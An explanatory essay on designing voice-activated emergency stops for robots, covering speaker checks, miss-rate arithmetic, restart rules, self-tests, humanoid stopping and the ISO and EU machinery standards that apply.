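The person who notices the danger may not be the one who normally controls the robot. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while someone else held the stop button. In one session, an arm changed direction and moved quickly towards a dancer's legs. The dancer had just glanced at the operator, who pressed the button as the arm neared the dancer's thigh. Participants discussed whether a robotics expert or a dance expert should hold the button. A voice stop open to everyone would let either of them stop the arm.

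Enrolment is hardly possible outside the home or factory. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026) reports a survey of 124 people about communicating with self-driving vehicles, in which "stop" was the clear favourite among the spoken commands. But a pedestrian cannot enrol with every passing car or delivery robot.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which repeals the Machinery Directive, tends to favour letting anyone stop a machine. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Stop controls also take priority over start controls. But control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead "to a hazardous situation". That requirement supports checking who is speaking only where a false stop is itself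 dangerous, and even then a safer way of stopping might work better.

Xiao and Cossovich make their wheelchair-mounted arm much harder to start than to stop. A request has to pass five checks before the arm moves, including whether the system has authorised the task and whether an interruption is still active. "Stop" skips all five, and the researchers don't describe any check on who is speaking.

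A rule about who may give orders can block a stop by accident. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) describes a robot that users can instruct to refuse orders from a particular person, who in the paper's example is a man called Rick. If the rule has no exception for "stop", the robot will refuse Rick's order to stop even when he is the only one who has seen a child behind it.

### Three checks in a row

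A robot may have to detect the word, match the voice and rule out a recording before it stops. Each check can reject a genuine command. If each rejects 5%, and the failures are independent, the share of commands that fail is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 14.3%.

With two emergencies a year, the chance of missing at least one rises from about 10% with the keyword spotter alone to 26%.

The overall miss rate is close to its highest when the three checks fail independently. It would be 15% if no two checks ever failed on the same command, and 5% if all three always failed together. Correlated failures therefore reduce the overall miss rate, but they also concentrate the misses on commands that are difficult for every check.

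Suppose that a tenth of commands are screams, and that each check rejects 32% of screams and 2% of calm commands. Each check still rejects 5% of commands overall. Together, the checks now miss 12.1% of commands instead of 14.3%. However, they miss 69% of screams and only 6% of calm commands. A manufacturer that reported only the overall figure would hide how often the checks miss screams, which are the failures that matter most.

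Correlation also makes a second attempt less useful. Someone whose voice always scores below the threshold will fail however many times they shout. If failures were independent, only 2% of people would fail twice in a row. In the example with screams, a person who screams twice has at least a 47% chance of failing both times.

### Hard cases

Suppose a household robot pins its owner against a worktop and a guest shouts "stop". The guest has never enrolled their voice, and the owner may not have enough breath to speak. With its threshold set on calm commands, the speaker check would reject about nine strangers in ten. This case clearly favours letting anyone stop the robot, although stopping it may not free the owner. The European Union's regulation requires an emergency stop to trigger or permit safeguard movements where necessary, such as opening a gripper. The guest also needs a way to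 release the owner, but a handle on the arm can provide this without spoken control of the robot.

A child who stops a robot while it is lifting a patient is a harder case. The patient may be frightened or in pain, and the arm could drop them if it loses power. But the child might have noticed that the patient's hand was caught, and checking who is speaking doesn't show whether the command is a warning or a prank. The robot should stop and hold the patient securely until a carer arrives. Under the regulation, a machine must not drop what it is holding, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. If the robot cannot stop safely in the middle of a lift, it is also unsafe for a nurse to stop it then.

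The case for checking who is speaking is strongest for a guard robot, because a burglar would want to stop it. But the burglar may be able to press the robot's emergency stop button instead, which the regulation requires to be clearly visible and quickly accessible on most machines. The robot could also mistake a teenager who forgot their keys for a burglar. A better design would let anyone stop the robot from moving, but the robot would still record, sound the alarm and call the owner, so an intruder would gain much less from shouting "stop".

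Somebody who shouts "stop" among ten robots may not know the dangerous robot's name, and the most common response in the Hamburg survey was a plain "stop". In machine safety, ISO already uses the term "span of control" for the part of a machine, the whole machine or the group of machines that one emergency stop covers. Under the European Union's regulation, the stop controls of machines designed to work together must also be able to stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous.

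The simplest rule is for every robot that detects "stop" to halt. Each robot then has the same miss rate and false-stop rate as it would alone. Robots could also pass the command to one another, so that a robot beside a noisy machine stops even if only its neighbour picked up the shout. If two neighbours each miss 5% of commands independently, both miss the same command 0.25% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both microphones pick up the same voice and much of the same noise. Sharing also spreads false stops. If each robot makes 200 false stops a year, a linked pair would halt up to 400 times and a linked group of ten up to 2,000 times, or once an hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

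It makes sense to link only robots that work close together or handle the same load. Names are useful for ordinary pauses, because "Robot four, pause" can halt one machine while the others carry on. A plain "stop" should never need a name, since the speaker may not have time to work out which robot to address.

### When the robot cannot hear

A speaker check prevents some false stops and some false restarts, but it makes blocked stops more likely, and a blocked stop can leave someone under a moving machine. Even a robot without a speaker check can miss a stop command because of noise.

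Noise can come from an attacker or from a faulty extractor fan. Both lower the signal-to-noise ratio and cause the speech recogniser to miss the word in the same way. Whatever the source of the noise, the manufacturer needs to protect people by providing a second way to stop the robot that does not depend on sound.

Adding a second check to a voice stop makes it more likely to fail, because either check can block the command, but giving the person a second, independent way to stop the robot makes failure less likely, because both have to fail. Suppose the voice stop misses 5% of commands and the person cannot reach a button in 20% of emergencies. Both then fail in 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of emergencies. If the voice stop has three checks and misses 14.3% of commands, both fail in 2.9% of emergencies. This assumes that the two fail for different reasons. A second microphone beside the first would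 add little, because the same noise would affect both.

Someone who can't press a button needs a different second way to stop the robot, such as a head-operated switch or a sensor that stops the arm on contact. The robot should also show when its voice stop is unavailable. The industrial humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* stands still if it loses communication with its safety system. A robot could do the same if its microphone failed. In a noisy room, it might be better for the robot to slow down and show a warning light, since otherwise any loud noise would stop it.

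Security features can also block stops. If a robot locks out spoken restarts after repeated failed attempts, the lockout must not apply to "stop". Otherwise, a person whose first few shouts failed could not try again.

### Why restarting needs a different rule

Wrongly accepting a restart command is far worse than wrongly rejecting one, as the spoofing calculation showed. A robot can therefore reasonably stop when anyone says "stop" but refuse all spoken commands to restart.

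The UR3e arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* shows the risk of making a robot as easy to restart as to stop. After an emergency stop, the word "okay" is enough to make the arm resume. Ordinary instructions have more safeguards, since they count only if the speaker ends with "execute", and the system shows the user its plan for approval before it moves.

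A robot arm that resumes on the word "okay" could restart just after it has stopped against a worker's hand. A colleague might run over and ask, "Are you okay?", and the software might pick the word out of the sentence. A speaker check might reject the colleague, but it would probably accept the injured worker's answer, "I'm okay." A rarer word would make such accidents less likely, but it would not protect against a recording, a cloned voice, or an enrolled user who speaks from the next room without seeing the worker.

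A physical reset avoids most of these problems because somebody has to come to the machine. According to IDEC, ISO 13850 requires the instructions to tell users to inspect the machine for the cause of the stop before they release the button. The EU regulation also requires that an operator can check that nobody is in the danger zone before starting the machine, or that the control system prevents a start while anyone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get out or prevent the start. Someone giving a voice command may not have inspected the machine or checked the danger zone.

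Factories sometimes restrict who can restart a machine. When several people are working inside a danger zone, IDEC suggests that each person put a personal padlock on the emergency stop button after pressing it. Nobody can then release the button until every worker has removed their own lock. This gives control over the restart to the people the machine could injure, whereas a voiceprint gives it to anyone who has enrolled, whether or not the machine could injure them.

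The strongest objection to requiring a physical reset is that some users cannot operate one. *VoicePilot* (2024) describes a speech interface for Obi, a robot that feeds people who may be unable to feed themselves. The interface has separate functions for stopping, pausing and starting. "Stop" permanently ends the current movement, while a paused movement can resume on a spoken command. If every halt needed a physical reset, a user who lives alone might have to wait hours for a carer to press a button before they could finish a meal.

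Distinguishing between stopping and pausing avoids this problem. A user who wants to chew can pause the arm and resume it by voice, if the arm is too slow and weak to cause injury. The regulation leaves some room for this, since it allows a device other than the usual one to restart the machine if doing so creates no hazard. After an emergency stop, the user would still need a physical control, but it could be a head switch instead of a button. A speaker check makes sense for the spoken "resume", because wrongly rejecting the user's voice would at worst delay the meal.

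## What a voice stop would have to show to count as a safety function

It is sensible to let any voice stop a robot and to allow a restart only from a physical control, but these rules protect nobody if the stop itself fails. Safety engineers therefore expect a manufacturer to show how rarely a stop fails, and they have an established method for showing this for buttons, gates and light curtains. The method works well for some parts of a voice stop, but not for the speech recogniser.

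### Performance levels

A safety function is something a machine's control system does to reduce the risk of injury, such as halting an arm when someone opens a gate. It needs a sensor, some logic and a means of stopping the motors. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades the whole function from a to e by its average rate of dangerous failures, which are those that leave it unable to work when someone needs it. A fault that only halts the machine doesn't count as dangerous.

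IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the ranges from the 2015 edition of the standard. The table converts them to failures per million hours and adds the average time between failures for a machine that runs day and night.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
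| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers choose the required level by asking whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 13850 sets a minimum of level c for emergency stops. This isn't especially demanding, since BG RCI explains that a single channel built from well-tried components can be enough.

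These levels are defined in failures per hour, while tests of voice stops measure the share of commands missed, so the figures must be converted before they can be compared. Suppose a button at the weak end of level c, with about 3 failures per million hours, is in use for 2,000 hours a year and tested once a year. If it breaks, it will have been out of order for 1,000 hours on average by the time of the test. The chance that it is broken in an emergency is therefore about 3 in a million times 1,000, or 0.3%. A voice stop that misses 5% of commands fails about 17 times as often. This comparison favours the button because it leaves out everyone who can't reach one.

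A voice stop doesn't get the robot's safety rating by being connected to it, either. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* rates each safety function of the company's arms at level d, with fewer than 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours. But the failure rate of any external device, such as a microphone, adds to the arm's.

### A broken wire and a deaf microphone

In an ordinary emergency stop circuit, current flows continuously through the button's closed contact. Pressing the button opens the contact, the signal drops to zero, and the controller stops the machine. Leuze's *E-Stop* describes the same logic for several linked machines, where pressing any button switches the signal to zero. A cut wire or loose plug also interrupts the current, causing a false stop that is a nuisance but makes the fault obvious immediately.

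A robot with a voice stop keeps moving until it detects the stop word. If the microphone dies, the program crashes or someone throws a coat over the robot, the system may hear nothing and the robot will carry on as if no one had spoken. The fault can stay hidden until someone shouts and the robot doesn't stop.

Self-tests could narrow this gap. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect. The table lists some tests a robot could run on its voice stop.

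| Self-test | Faults it could find | Faults it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the microphone signal is never completely flat | Dead microphone, broken cable | Covered microphone |
| Play a tone and check that the microphone picks it up | Dead or covered microphone | Crashed recogniser |
| Compare several microphones | One weak microphone | A cover over all of them |
| Require a regular signal from the recogniser | Crashed recogniser | A recogniser that runs but misses words |
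| Play a recorded "stop" and check that the stop signal arrives | A break anywhere up to the motor controller | Misses of other voices or of screams |
| Measure the background noise | A room too loud for the voice stop | A shout that is hard to recognise in a quiet room |

Playing a recorded "stop" is the most thorough of these tests, but the filter that subtracts the sound of the robot's own loudspeaker would also remove the test word. The test therefore has to bypass the filter, which then needs a separate test.

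Frequent testing greatly reduces the time that hidden faults go undetected. If a microphone fails unnoticed once every two years on average, it will be out of action about 21% of the time with yearly testing, but only 0.07% with a daily self-test. If the recogniser also misses 5% of commands when everything works, the chance that a shouted command fails is about 25% with yearly testing and 5.1% with daily testing. Testing every minute would barely improve on that, because nearly all the remaining failures are commands missed by a working recogniser.

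The robot also has to respond when a self-test fails. According to IFA, the 2015 edition allows some designs that rely on regular tests, up to level c, to warn people of the hazard instead of stopping the machine. For a voice stop, a warning lamp seems reasonable as long as the physical button still works.

A designer could let the robot move only while somebody keeps talking to it. A failed microphone would then stop the robot, much as releasing an enabling switch does. But speech from a television could also keep the robot moving, and few people want to talk continuously while a robot does chores.

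### Why a miss is not a broken part

Failure rates work well for parts that wear out. Engineers can count how many switching cycles a contact survives, and they can fit two contacts because both are unlikely to fail at the same moment. IFA calls these random hardware failures and distinguishes them from systematic faults, which are present from the design stage. An undersized component or a programming error is in every copy and causes problems whenever the same conditions recur. A second copy would have the same fault, so manufacturers deal with systematic faults through careful development and checking.

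A recogniser's misses are much closer to systematic faults than to random ones. If a model misses a particular scream, every robot running the same software will miss it too, given the same sound. Running the model twice inside one robot therefore doesn't help. Two different models help only when they miss different shouts, and models trained mostly on calm speech will probably miss many of the same ones.

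Unlike an ordinary programming error, a miss has no faulty line of code to find and correct. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in a journal of the German accident insurers, argues that classical methods can't rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. Tiny changes in the input can alter the result, the reasons for a decision are often unclear, and nobody can test every situation. The established standards for safety functions still apply, but their methods only partly apply to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, was the first document on functional safety and AI. It offers guidance, but a manufacturer can't obtain a performance level by following it.

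A recogniser can still have a probability of failure even if it always responds the same way to a given recording, because nobody knows in advance which shout it will get. Testers can estimate that probability by drawing shouts at random from the kind that occur in emergencies and measuring the share it misses. The difficulty is collecting enough shouts like these.

### How many successes would be enough

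IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades functions needed at most once a year by their chance of failure each time they are needed, which is also what a miss rate measures. Machinery standards almost always use failures per hour instead, and a factory with two emergencies a year would exceed the once-a-year limit, so the scale is useful here only as a numerical comparison.

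The table lists how many test commands a manufacturer would need to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below each band's upper limit. The third column uses the earlier formula for tests with no misses.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Commands needed with no miss | Commands needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
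| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

VoiceGuard's 20 successes are fewer than the 29 needed for the lowest band. The 40 in the test by Telkes and colleagues would be enough if they had not all come from one person. To match the level c button tested once a year, a voice stop would need about 1,000 successes in a row. Even that would not earn it a safety integrity level, because each level also has requirements for hardware and development.

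Collecting a thousand test commands is easier than making them resemble those in real emergencies, including the rare and difficult ones. If a tenth of emergency commands are screams, a test of 299 commands in the right proportions contains about 30 screams, which can show at best that the robot misses fewer than one scream in ten. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100 for screams alone, the manufacturer needs 299 screams, or about 3,000 commands in total. The same assurance for each of four kinds of voice at each of three noise levels requires 12 × 299 = 3,588 commands, ideally from hundreds of people.

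None of those people will be truly terrified, but robots already in use could provide more realistic data. If each robot had two emergencies a year, 1,000 robots would receive about 2,000 emergency commands a year. But a robot's log records only the commands it detected. To count the ones it missed, the manufacturer would have to store continuous recordings from workplaces or homes and have somebody search them, which many customers would refuse.

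The count also starts again when the manufacturer changes the model. A new version may be better on average and still miss shouts that the old one detected. Testing the new version on old recordings helps find these cases, provided the developers didn't train it on those recordings.

### A certified button for a robot that must keep its balance

Even if a voice stop passed all of these tests, a correctly recognised command would still have no certified way to stop a walking humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study from August 2026, identifies the problem by comparing a humanoid with an ordinary emergency stop.

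The comparison starts from a published Siemens example in which a button stops a conventional machine. Its calculated failure rates are extremely low.

| Part of the chain | What it does | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The button signals a stop | 0.906 |
| Evaluation | A safety controller processes the signal | 5.00 |
| Reaction | Two heavy-duty switches, called contactors, cut the power | 1.45 |
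| Total | | 7.35 |

This amounts to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, a lower rate than any in the range for level e. Most of that rate comes from the controller's electronics, and about an eighth comes from the button.

A voice stop would replace the button and keep the certified controller. On a fixed arm, it could also keep the contactors, which cut power to the motors. A humanoid can't use them while it is walking, because it would fall without power to keep adjusting its joints. Its safe state is standing still with the motors and balancing software running. Unlike a switched-off machine, it leaves that state if the software crashes, a sensor drops out or someone pushes it too hard.

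A humanoid can't just freeze either. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down somewhere suitable first, and braking too hard can topple it. On most machines a faster stop is safer, but a humanoid's software must find the fastest stop that doesn't make the robot fall.

The Siemens engineers built a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, which carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a wireless link sent stop commands from the safety controller to the robot. All the equipment up to that link used certified components. The robot's onboard computer, which receives the command, is not safety-rated, and nobody has established a failure rate for the balancing software.

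The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest after receiving a stop command. The engineers estimated the worst-case total response time at about 1.1 seconds, but they appear to have used the measured wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the link's permitted maximum of 192 milliseconds, the total is almost 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed used in the standard on safety distances, would cover about 2 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the cell.

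The engineers also cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but still compatible with the robot falling in up to 22% of such stops. The engineers left full measurements of stopping distance, reliability and unnecessary stops to a later study.

A voice stop on this humanoid would have a known failure rate only for the middle of the chain, between the recogniser and the robot's own computer. The robot already has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but the engineers left this function out of their safety argument because they could not show how reliable it was. They treat it as a useful extra, and a voice stop would belong in the same category.

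Standards committees have begun to address cases where stopping a machine is itself dangerous. According to CENELEC's *Sicherheit von Maschinen* (2026), an amendment to the parallel standard IEC 62061 adds provisions for faulty parts of a control system when stopping the machine immediately would increase other risks. The amendment helps define what a machine should do after a fault, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for balancing software.

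### The rules in factories and in homes

The 2025 industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, was written for robots that are safe once they stop. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. The Siemens study found that no dedicated standard for industrial humanoids existed yet. The general standards are also changing. The revised ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) covers how to specify an emergency stop function, and a new draft of the companion standard on checking such functions came out in February 2026.

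Requirements are looser in homes, even though the people there are less prepared. The service robot standard, ISO 13482, is under revision. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

EU machinery law applies to manufacturers of both workplace and household robots. It doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk, an exemption that might cover a small, weak household robot. Employers also have duties. German law, as BG RCI quotes it, requires powered equipment to have a conspicuously marked stop device that people can reach quickly, with a similar exception. A home has no employer to train guests or check the microphone, so automatic self-tests matter more there.

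The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, without a transition period. Its list of safety components includes those that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a keyword spotter that engineers train once and never change. A detector that keeps adapting to its owner's voice fits the description much better.

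The new machinery rules may apply for over a year and a half without detailed requirements for AI safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) orders the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* explains that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to act, and that manufacturers should in principle avoid separate assessments under the AI Act and the machinery rules. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no immediate new obligations for all machinery.

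How a manufacturer describes its voice stop could affect which of these rules apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that a component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks. A company that sells "voice pause" as a convenience may therefore have less to prove than one that promises the robot will stop in an emergency, even though people in danger will shout "stop" at either robot.

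### What wireless stops suggest

Standards can change to allow a new kind of emergency stop, as they did for wireless ones. The standard for machines' electrical equipment long did not allow emergency stops on portable wireless controls. After wireless controls gained their own standard, IEC 62745, the next edition of the electrical standard allowed these stops. In sicher ist sicher's *Trends & Innovationen* (2018), the IFA engineer Georg Nischalke-Fehn describes how the same approach could work with an ordinary tablet, which isn't reliable enough to carry out a safety function.

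IFA put the tablet in a frame with a real emergency stop button and two enabling switches. Electronics in the frame send the button's state in a message protected by an identifier, a sequence number and a checksum. The tablet passes the message on but can't alter it undetected. The machine's safety controller checks each message for loss, delay or corruption, and carries out the app's commands only if the messages are valid. The tablet can crash or run bad software without making the safety functions unreliable. Engineers call this kind of link a black channel because they don't need to know what happens inside it.

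A voice stop could use much of this design. A certified module could hold the microphones, run the self-tests and send regular messages to the safety controller. If the messages stopped because a cable broke or a program crashed, the controller would halt the robot or light a warning lamp.

This approach would not solve the problem of missed words. IFA could leave the tablet out of the safety argument because a button and a safety controller on either side of it performed the safety-critical tasks. A speech recogniser performs a safety-critical task itself, since it alone determines whether anyone said "stop". A shout also has no sequence number or checksum, so the controller can't detect a missed one. Wireless stops are a good precedent for connecting a voice stop to the motors, but a voice stop also needs evidence about speech recognition, which a button does not.

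### An extra stop without a certificate

A manufacturer can offer a voice stop in addition to the button before that evidence exists. Price (2023), in *Researchers Develop Voice Control for Machining Equipment*, suggests that a machine could shut down when its operator yells "help!", with the usual buttons still in place. German test bodies have criteria for what they call assistance systems. Beckers explains that such a system may only supplement the safety functions a machine needs and gets no formal credit for reducing risk. It must not create new hazards, and its limits must be clear to users.

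An extra stop can still prevent injuries even if it isn't formally credited as a safety function. In the earlier example, adding one reduced the share of emergencies with no working stop from 20% to 1%.

The usual reply is that people will rely on the voice stop and neglect the button. Beckers warns that public impressions of AI can influence what users expect from such systems, and it is easy to see how a few successful shouts could have the same effect. Whether this cancels the benefit depends mostly on the miss rate. Let *u* be the share of emergencies in which the person can't reach the button, *m* the voice stop's miss rate, and *r* the share of people within reach of the button who shout and never press it. The robot then fails to stop in

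*um* + (1 − *u*)*rm*

of emergencies, assuming that the button always works. Without the voice stop, the share is *u*. The voice stop does more harm than good when *r* is greater than

*u*(1 − *m*) / ((1 − *u*)*m*).

With *u* at 20% and *m* at 5%, this limit is above 100%. The voice stop would be worth having even if nobody pressed the button, because 5% of emergencies would end badly instead of 20%. Outdoors, the better of Sentler's detectors missed 13 of 20 attempts, which lowers the limit to about 13%. If a larger share than that of the people within reach of the button relied on shouting, the voice stop would make the robot more dangerous.

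This calculation probably overstates the harm, since most people whose shout fails will try the button next and lose a second or two. But it leaves out how manufacturers and employers rely on the voice stop. Nischalke-Fehn observes that makers of control apps like to treat a safe emergency stop as all that machine safety requires, although it can't make up for an unsafe control system. A company might similarly put the button in a less convenient place because customers can always shout.

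No published trial has measured how a voice stop changes people's use of the button. In Sentler's survey, far more people chose shouting than pressing the button, even without being told that the robot would respond, so some of the apparent overreliance may be what people do anyway. A manufacturer could measure the effect by giving two groups the same robot, telling only one group about the voice stop, and staging a harmless fault within reach of the button. If the informed group took longer to press the button, the difference would be the delay that the voice stop adds when it fails.
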